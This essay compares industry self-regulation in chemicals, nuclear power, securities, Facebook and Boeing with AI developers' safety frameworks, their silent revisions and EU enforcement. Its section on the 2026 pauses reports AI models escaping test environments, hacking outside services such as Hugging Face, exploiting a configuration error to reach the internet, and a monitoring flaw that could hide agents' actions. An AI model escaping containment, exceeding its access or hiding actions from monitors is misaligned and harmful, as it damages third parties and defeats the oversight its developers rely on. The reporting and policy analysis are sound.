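The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), the American chemical industry's main trade association, required members to take part in its safety programme, Responsible Care, so a company could not leave the programme without leaving the association. The CMA created the programme in 1989. Public opinion of the industry had fallen sharply in the 1980s, especially after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies, so each company's reputation depended on the others' conduct.

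The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices. A company had to have a plan for reducing waste, for example, but could decide by how much. Each year, every company assessed itself and sent the CMA the result, signed by the company's chief executive. Nobody outside had to verify it. The CMA could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but never did in the programme's first decade. Antitrust law also limited how far competitors could punish one another.

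In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, published in 2000, King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked anyway. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. American law required plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals. The researchers weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, and then compared each plant with others of its size making similar products:

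relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions predicted from size and product.

Companies that polluted more than predicted were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, as were large companies and those with well-known names. Treaties on currency controls tended to attract governments that already complied, whereas companies with more to clean up may have joined Responsible Care because they had more to gain from the good reputation that membership provided.

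King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than other companies. In their simplest comparison, members' relative emissions improved more slowly, by 0.045 points a year on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.8. When they controlled for all company traits that stayed the same over time, they could no longer distinguish the difference from zero. That method depends mostly on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it had little chance of finding an effect. King and Lenox described the claim that members did worse as "weakly supported".

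A second test compared the years before and after the programme began. From 1990, the rate at which non-members cut their total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points a year, while the rate for members rose by only about 2 points. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies. Total emissions in the industry fell by almost half over the whole period, so members were cutting pollution too.

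King and Lenox offer two other explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more fully at first, which would have made them look dirtier, and they may already have made the easy cuts. The programme may also have helped indirectly, by shifting critics' attention to companies that had stayed out.

Later studies used instrumental variables to account for companies choosing whether to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside. But in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found that members had far fewer accidents. One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion harms the company's own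 plant and workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Self-regulation may work better when it teaches companies how to do something they already want to do.

Economists disagree about whether voluntary pollution programmes work. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list studies that found them effective, others that found them useless and some that found them harmful. The programmes differ in who checks compliance and what happens to members that fail. Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory in 2005, as *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* explains. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a federal government report credited King and Lenox's research with helping to improve Responsible Care.

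### When a regulator stands behind the promise

The American nuclear industry also polices itself, through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which its companies set up after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The institute's inspectors visit and assess plants. King and Lenox report that the institute had twice shown its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. The institute could therefore threaten a member with a loss that the CMA could not. It had two other advantages: it had fewer members, and regulation protected them from much of the competition that tempts companies to cut corners.

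Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied the influence of regulators more systematically. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers to reduce or waive penalties for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and fix them. A company that uses this programme presents itself as policing its own conduct. Short and Toffel followed, from 1993 to 2003, industrial facilities covered by the federal Clean Air Act to see which then complied better with the law.

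Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators often inspected them and their competitors, and less likely when they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions. A manager who volunteers may already believe in the programme, while one who signs up during an enforcement case may mainly want the case to end. Because companies chose when to join, the result can't show whether the threat weakened their commitment or brought in less committed companies.

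Facilities with poor compliance records were also significantly less likely to follow through. Those are the facilities a regulator most needs to change, which limits what self-policing can do. Short and Toffel conclude that self-policing can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

Customers can help enforce outside standards. In *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, Christmann and Taylor (2005) surveyed companies in China that independent certifiers had approved under International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standards, such as those for quality and environmental management. The companies complied to different degrees, depending on what their customers wanted, how closely customers monitored them and whether the companies expected customers to punish failures. A certificate therefore did not guarantee full compliance, and certificates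 are less reliable still where companies pay their own auditors.

### Foreign companies on American stock exchanges

A foreign company that lists its shares in New York binds itself to American securities law. It must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), publish accounts in the form the SEC requires and accept that American shareholders may sue it. Economists call this "bonding". A controlling family that could otherwise take money out of the company gives up some of that freedom, and in return outside investors should pay more for the shares.

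In *Why Are Foreign Firms Listed in the U.S. Worth More?* (2004), Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz found that at the end of 1997 foreign companies with American listings were worth 16.5 per cent more, relative to their assets, than other companies from the same countries. The difference was 37 per cent for those on the major exchanges. Some of this gap must come from selection, since companies with better prospects have more reason to raise money abroad.

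For years it was much easier to enter this arrangement than to leave it. A company could take its shares off the exchange, but it still had to report to the SEC unless it had fewer than 300 shareholders living in the United States. Even then, its duties could return if the number rose again, and it could not control who bought its shares. In June 2007 the SEC's Rule 12h-6 began to let a company end its registration permanently if American trading made up no more than 5 per cent of worldwide trading in its shares over a year and it met some other conditions. In the terms used above, X fell suddenly while the other duties stayed the same.

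Many companies left once the rule took effect. Business groups blamed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The act made executives certify their company's accounts and required expensive checks of internal controls. If these costs were the main reason for leaving, shareholders should have welcomed the departures.

Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz tested this in *Why Do Foreign Firms Leave U.S. Equity Markets?* (2010), using departures from 2002 to 2008. The companies that left had been growing more slowly than those that stayed and needed less outside money. On average, share prices fell when a company announced it was leaving, though by less under the new rule. When the SEC adopted the rule, share prices did worse at companies whose insiders had more opportunity to enrich themselves than at companies for which the act was most expensive.

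These results fit the bonding explanation better than the cost explanation. A company accepts strict rules while it needs investors' money, and its insiders prefer to escape the rules once it doesn't. Share prices could also have fallen because investors took the announcement as a sign of poor growth prospects, even if the law protected nobody. But poor growth prospects would not easily explain why the effect of the rule depended on how much freedom insiders had.

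The law also gave less protection than its text implied. Jordan Siegel found in *Can Foreign Firms Bond Themselves Effectively by Renting U.S. Securities Laws?* (2005) that the SEC and minority shareholders had seldom enforced the law effectively against foreign companies. Some insiders at Mexican companies took assets and escaped punishment. Others behaved well through an economic downturn, and their companies later found it easier to raise money. Siegel concluded that reputation explained the success of these listings better than the threat of legal action did.

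### Facebook's two orders

A company cannot leave a settlement at will. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then making it public. Facebook settled without paying a fine. The consent order became final in August 2012 and was to last 20 years. It required Facebook to stop misrepresenting its privacy settings, run a privacy programme and obtain an outside assessment every two years.

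The order mattered mainly because it let the FTC seek fines if Facebook broke its promise to users again. The FTC could not usually fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it could seek more than $40,000 for each violation of an order. Before the order, Facebook could have changed the promise at will.

Monitoring was still weak. In 2015 Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on its users through a personality quiz. In 2017 PwC, the accounting firm Facebook had hired for the assessments, reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. The FTC opened an investigation only after newspapers reported the affair in March 2018. Facebook later said the data might have come from as many as 87 million people.

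In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, which the FTC said was almost 20 times the largest privacy penalty any country had imposed before. It also had to create an independent privacy committee on its board. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify compliance personally and could face civil or criminal penalties for a false certification. No industry club has comparable powers over a member's board or chief executive.

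But the fine was only about 9 per cent of Facebook's revenue in 2018, and its shares rose when the press first reported the amount. If a court had counted each of the 87 million users as one violation, the maximum penalty would have been about $3.5 trillion, several times what the company was worth. Nobody expected a court to impose that, so the maximum was of little use for estimating what Facebook risked.

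The FTC's commissioners approved the Facebook settlement by three votes to two. The majority argued that a trial would have taken years and probably produced less. Rohit Chopra, who dissented, objected that the settlement left Facebook's business model intact and protected its executives from claims over past conduct. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had broken the newer order too, and proposed to bar it from profiting from data on users under 18. Meta denied the allegations and challenged the proceeding in court.

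### Boeing's agreement with prosecutors

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. In January 2021 the Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, because two of the company's technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the software. Boeing signed a deferred prosecution agreement at the same time, under which prosecutors would drop the charge after three years if the company improved its compliance programme and reported on its progress.

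Boeing also agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, made up of $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a $243.6 million criminal penalty. The agreement did not require an independent monitor, so prosecutors relied largely on what Boeing told them.

On 5 January 2024, two days before the three-year agreement was due to end, a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX in flight. That May, the Justice Department found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to design and enforce a programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing disagreed. The accident was not itself a breach, but without it prosecutors might have examined the company's record less closely.

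The finding allowed prosecutors to revive the charge, and in July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty. Under the deal, it would have paid a second penalty of $243.6 million, spent $455 million on safety and compliance, and accepted an independent monitor for three years. In December a federal judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the deal. He objected to the role of diversity policy in choosing the monitor and to the court's limited say over the monitor's work.

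In May 2025, weeks before a trial was due to start, the department instead agreed not to prosecute Boeing. The new penalty and the compliance spending stayed the same, and Boeing added $444.5 million for the victims' families, but it no longer had to plead guilty, and a compliance consultant replaced the monitor. O'Connor dismissed the case that November, writing that he did not think the agreement served the public interest but that he had no authority to stop it for that reason. Some of the families challenged the dismissal in a federal appeals court. The agreement lasts two years, so Boeing was still under it in 2026.

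### Why prosecutors hold back

Prosecutors had a credible legal threat against Boeing but twice chose not to carry it out in full, partly because they risked losing. In 2022, a jury acquitted the only person they had charged over the deception, a former chief technical pilot. Prosecutors told the court that the 2025 agreement secured money and reforms that a trial might not.

Another reason is that a conviction could harm people who had no part in the offence. A conviction could have led agencies to bar Boeing from federal contracts, which provide more than a third of its revenue, although agencies can grant exceptions. The government buys military aircraft from Boeing and has few other suppliers. In 2002 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, collapsed after prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice in the Enron case. The Supreme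 Court overturned its conviction three years later.

Fear of another Andersen may be a weaker reason for leniency than prosecutors have often assumed. In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, Gabriel Markoff looked for publicly traded companies that failed because of a federal conviction between 2001 and 2010, and found none. But prosecutors may have charged only the companies they expected to survive, so his result doesn't prove that a conviction would have been safe for Boeing.

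After the panel blew out, the FAA capped Boeing's production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month. It raised the cap to 42 only in October 2025, after checking the company's production lines. The cap limited Boeing's sales for as long as its factories fell short, but it didn't threaten the company's existence. Because the FAA could raise the cap in steps, Boeing had a reason to keep improving that a single fine would not have given it.

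## How AI developers have kept and rewritten their safety commitments

When AI developers made their first safety commitments, no regulator could block a product because its developer had broken one. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies signed over the following year. They promised to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Other promises were broad, such as "advancing AI safety research". The White House set no penalty for breaking the commitments and assigned nobody to check compliance.

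At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further by each promising to publish a safety framework. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds in their framework. Each company set its own thresholds, so outsiders could not easily tell when the second promise applied.

### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe AI risks and what it will do at stated thresholds. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must have certain safeguards, usually against theft and misuse of the model. If the safeguards aren't ready, a strict framework requires the developer to delay the model or stop training it.

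Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In May 2025 the company decided it could no longer adequately show that its models posed little risk of helping novices make chemical or biological weapons. It therefore activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which include programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones.

Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, believes these safeguards would have been weaker without it. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that blocking misuse needed help from many departments with other priorities, and that the policy gave them a common goal. Karnofsky worked for Anthropic, but his praise for the old commitments is more credible because he was arguing for looser ones at the time.

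### Two attempts to score the promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. Two researchers scored every case separately, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 per cent of cases and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

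The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means only that the researchers found no published evidence, and companies have good reason to keep their defences secret, since publishing the details could help thieves. Some of the companies also developed few models of their own.

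The scores can also overstate how well companies did. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92 per cent, partly because half the companies made no such models and still got the points. Where a promise was vague, the researchers gave credit for any constructive step towards it. Every company earned points for reporting its models' capabilities, which also helps to promote the models. The study therefore can't show how much the commitments changed companies' behaviour, and its evidence was almost two years old by December 2026.

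*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the requirements of 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A framework that combined the best parts of all 12 would have scored 54 per cent, so most developers could have promised much more by adopting commitments that others had already made.

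Every developer scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision. An outsider would struggle to show that a developer had broken a promise worded this way.

The study assessed documents, and a developer may do more or less than its framework requires, so a low score does not prove careless conduct. The researchers also had to judge how well each text met each criterion. One of them, Siméon Campos, had led the work on the risk-management scheme behind the criteria, so a low score partly measures how far a framework departs from his own proposal. Even so, vague wording makes a developer harder to hold to account, whichever scheme one prefers.

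### Changes that the announcements left out

Both studies scored companies at one point in time, but developers keep rewriting their frameworks. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks, with the accompanying announcements and lists of changes. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covered, when it applied or how strongly it bound the developer.

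For each material change, he asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn about it. A silent revision is a material change that this account does not identify. Let M be the number of material changes, S the number the account does not mention at all, and P the number it mentions only in part, for instance by naming the general subject without saying what changed. The silent revision rate then has two versions:

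strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

Across the eight revisions for which developers published an account, M was 392, S was 118 and P was 134. The strict rate, which counts both S and P, was 252 out of 392, or 64 per cent. The lenient rate, which counts only S, was 118 out of 392, or 30 per cent.

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
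| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, first version to second | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, version 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to version 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

One of Google DeepMind's thresholds originally applied to a model that could substantially accelerate AI research, for example to double its 2020 to 2024 rate. The company removed the number and the dates when it revised the text, and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had committed to keep enabling outside research and government access. The next version of its commitments left outside testing to the company's discretion, and its list of twelve changes did not mention this.

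The table leaves out xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions. Those revisions contained 88 material changes, and counting them all as silent would raise the strict rate to 71 per cent.

Of the material changes to existing commitments, 75 per cent weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it somewhere less binding. Developers also added 173 new commitments, which this figure excludes. If all of those strengthened the frameworks, weakening changes would make up 48 per cent of the total.

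Weakenings were also more likely than strengthenings to go unannounced. On the strict reading, 70 per cent of weakenings were unannounced, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings, and weakenings had the higher rate in seven of the eight revisions. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide them. The staff who write an announcement may be proudest of what they have added. But a reader who relies on announcements will get too favourable a picture.

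Zhu was the only human coder, and he also designed the coding rules and settled the disputed cases. The other coders were Claude language models, made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. Models from one family may misread documents in the same way, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent people would be. On a sample of 50 commitments, two further Claude models produced strict rates of 52 and 55 per cent, against 58 per cent under Zhu's codes.

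Most of the differences between those two models' ratings and his were over whether an account described a change fully or only in part. These differences affect the strict rate but not the lenient one, so the lenient finding, that developers left about 30 per cent of changes unmentioned, is more reliable. Both rates count a small change of scope and the loss of a major promise equally. Nobody has measured revisions of other industries' standards in this way, so it isn't clear whether AI developers are unusual.

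A redline, a copy of the document with every change marked, solves much of the problem. Anthropic has published redlines for most of its recent revisions, but not for its largest, version 3.0.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy could require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its safety measures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer contains that pledge.

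Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, sets out the main changes.

| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause development and release | No promise to pause |
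| ASL-3 safeguards, already in use | Anthropic's own commitment | Anthropic's own commitment |
| Protection of weights against state-backed thieves | Anthropic's own commitment, at a later threshold | Recommendation for the industry |
| Models that could automate AI research | Anthropic must argue in writing that it has made the risks acceptable | Similar argument recommended for the industry; Anthropic pursues its own safety goals |
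| Overall assessment of risk | No regular report | Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic argued mainly that one company cannot keep the world safe by pausing alone. If it paused while less careful developers continued, it would fall behind the frontier and lose much of its ability to do safety research. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

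Karnofsky puts more weight on flaws in the old design. The next thresholds seemed to call for defences against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross those thresholds within two years. He saw no way to build such defences in that time without halting development, potentially for years, or restricting it almost as severely. He also expected a long period in which nobody could show convincingly whether the risk was low or high. More than nine months after activating ASL-3, and despite a large trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk it was meant to address was high. He thought a pause based on such inconclusive evidence might look like a false alarm and persuade nobody else to slow down.

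Critics said Anthropic had broken a promise. In replies to Karnofsky's post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Another said people had made career decisions because of the pledge. Several argued that a company has committed to nothing if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it chooses. One pointed out that the executives who approved the change stood to make fortunes when Anthropic listed its shares.

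Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But he said he had always expected a new kind of policy to change drastically, and that critics had given few specific examples of who had promised what. His earlier writing had described escape clauses. That is a fair defence of Karnofsky, but it doesn't address the complaint about what other employees told people.

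Williams and Freund were hostile to Anthropic's revision at first but came to view it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest statement of the company's limits to a promise it would not keep. They also valued the new Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and it is rarely required to have an outsider review a report.

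Anthropic loosened the pledge as the burdensome part came closer, as the theory of time inconsistency predicts. Karnofsky's explanation, that the company had learned from experience, also predicts a revision at about the same time. The direction of the changes somewhat favours the first explanation. In Zhu's count, version 3.0 weakened, removed or relocated 56 existing commitments, strengthened four and added 26. A company that had only learned more might have tightened more of its old rules, although one that had decided to replace fixed rules with public reporting would also have removed and added many commitments.

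Anthropic explained at length why it removed the pause pledge, but it did not mention 27 of the 86 material changes. For example, it removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and it moved its commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

The old pledge was always conditional. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival bringing the world close to catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover cases where any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. This is a competitor clause, which lets a developer loosen a safeguard because rivals have not adopted it.

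In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall chance of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

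The best argument for such clauses is that safeguards on one model do little if customers can switch to a model without them. The careful developer loses money and influence, and the danger remains. Reciprocal promises are also normal in trade agreements, and a company that must keep its promises whatever its competitors do may promise very little. A clause written in advance at least lets outsiders know when the promise may lapse, and OpenAI's requires the company to say so if it does.

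When one developer makes an exception to its safety commitments, others may cite it to justify their own. Suppose five developers each have a model that carries a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster without safeguards and 0.2 per cent with them. While all five use safeguards, the combined chance is about 1 per cent. If one drops them, it rises to about 2.8 per cent. The other four may then follow one at a time, each arguing that it adds only 1.8 points to a risk that already exists, until the total reaches about 10 per cent.

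OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would slow this decline in standards but might not stop it, since a developer can stay slightly more protective than a rival while both lower their standards. Stelling and colleagues also warn that standards could weaken collectively, because several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors. Trade agreements limit the problem by letting a panel decide whether a country has violated its commitments, whereas under a competitor clause, the developer that wants to loosen its safeguards decides whether a rival's conduct justifies doing so.

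Before version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic promised strong future safeguards but kept the right to lower them. It now promises weaker ones, which it will raise if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's more effective safeguards if the cost is similar. This could raise standards, but only if some developer strengthens its safeguards first. Anthropic never had to meet the old clause's conditions for lowering safeguards, because it could rewrite the policy instead.

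### The pauses of 2026

Five months after Anthropic gave up its pledge, AI developers did begin to pause. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models on research tasks that let them execute code. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company later paused some training for two weeks and that its largest planned training runs were still on hold on 18 August.

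OpenAI's framework seems to have played some part in the two-week pause. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* links the pause both to the attack and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the framework's "Critical" level for hacking ability. At that level, the framework calls for safeguards during development. But OpenAI had just publicly lost control of its models, so it had strong reasons to stop regardless of the framework. It was also rewriting the framework at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Like Anthropic, OpenAI revised its rules just as its models approached a threshold where those rules would restrict the company most.

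Anthropic's models breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. In August, the company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By then, its policy no longer contained a general promise to pause.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The second pause covered its most capable models and lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and they found several ways out. OpenAI closed these and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked.

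Outsiders could confirm only part of that work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two evaluation groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

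Anthropic announced another delay on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. By the company's account, the delay did not follow an incident. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Six weeks is a substantial delay when leading American developers are often only a few months apart.

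Anthropic had gone public that month, which gave it a new reason to avoid delays. Its shares were up about 10 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. That gives no sign that investors punished the delay, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

Anthropic has also kept some of the promises in its new policy. In August it published its *Risk Report* (2026), which lists changes to the policy since the previous report. In October it completed a goal from its safety roadmap almost three months early. The goal, described in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), was to build a system that could find ways around its weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Because Anthropic chose both the goal and the test of success, this is stronger evidence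 that it followed its own plan than that its models became safer.

Other promises have barely been tested. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy set a research threshold for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and in November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Anthropic had changed that threshold by August, so the figures may not be directly comparable. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a *Financial Times* report, says Anthropic activated part of its policy that month. Under version 3.0, crossing the research threshold committed the company to pursue goals that it says are not "hard commitments".

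These pauses weaken the claim that developers will never slow down in a race, and Anthropic's pauses show that a company may slow down without having promised to. They are weaker evidence of whether the old pledge would have held. Most followed embarrassing security failures, and each lasted days or weeks, whereas Karnofsky feared that the old commitments might require a halt of years. The developers also chose when to stop and set their own conditions for resuming.

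In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but writes that the company would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He recommends that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which it says it may lengthen.

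## The laws, codes and accords that now bind AI developers

AI developers first wrote safety frameworks voluntarily, but since 2025 governments have begun to attach legal duties to them. The EU and California have laws in force, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Developers have also made new voluntary pledges. A company can withdraw from some of these arrangements at will, but would have to leave a market to avoid others.

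| Arrangement | What compliance earns | Who checks | Maximum penalty | How a company can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Access to the EU market | The Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Stop offering its models in the EU |
| EU Code of Practice | A recognised way to show compliance with the Act | AI Office | None of its own | Withdraw its signature; the Act still applies |
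| California's SB 53 | Freedom from penalties | Attorney General | $1m per violation | It can't, but it can rewrite its own framework |
| California's SB 813 | Evidence to use if someone sues | An auditor the company hires | None for skipping the audit | Stop commissioning audits |
| New York's RAISE Act | Freedom from penalties | Attorney General and a new state office | $1m, then $3m for later violations | Keep its models out of New York |
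| White House accord | Political goodwill | An outside auditor | None | Stop taking part |
| Pledges on embedded evaluators | Public trust | Evaluators the company admits | None | Withdraw their access |

### The EU's AI Act and its code

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has special rules for general-purpose models, which people can use for many tasks. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that every provider must document its models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

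The Act describes these duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. Signatories must give the AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria for managing risk. They can revise it, but Zhu notes that they must send the AI Office each update.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign at all. Meta must still obey the Act and find its own way to show that it does. A company would therefore gain little by leaving the Code unless it objected to the Code's particular methods.

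The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models itself, order changes and impose fines. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market.

The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, and The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* describes new channels for complaints and whistleblowers. But the Office depends heavily on what companies tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders complaining that the most demanding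 duties rest on providers' own declarations.

### The Commission's first questions

The AI Office used its new powers for the first time on 29 August 2026, when it sent companies formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides the requests into two sets. One covered safety, security, outside testing and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The requests are legally binding, and companies that give misleading answers risk a fine.

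In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on other organisations that summer, and it sent further questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall view. It had learned of some cases from the press. Companies can report only what they know, and ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the two companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

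Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies but might wait until January 2027. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Any case would have to settle whether the Act covers what happened. Some lawyers argue that it applies to models on the market but not to models a company is still testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official told reporters the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the incidents were a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the courts accept neither argument, a developer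 could lose control of an unreleased model without breaching the Act.

The Commission also has to consider how the United States will react. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened a response. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research group that has urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Four months in, the Commission had asked many questions but had not opened a formal case under these rules. That pace is ordinary for an EU investigation, so it is too early to call it lenient.

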